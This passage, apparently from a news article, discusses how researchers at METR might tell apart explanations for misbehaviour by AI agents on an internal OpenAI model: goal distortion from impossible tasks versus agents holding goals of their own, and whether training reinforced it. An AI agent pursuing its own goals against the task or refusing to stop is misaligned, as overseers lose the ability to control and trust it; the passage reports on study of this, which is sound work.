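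Further experiments could help separate the explanations. If impossible tasks distorted the agents' goal, the agents should behave well once they have solvable tasks and a rewarded way to stop. If the agents had goals of their own, they should pursue the same goals in unrelated work, even where doing so doesn't help with the task. The Decoder lists similar questions that METR wants independent investigators to pursue, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues could not run such experiments on the internal model because they had no access to it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either.
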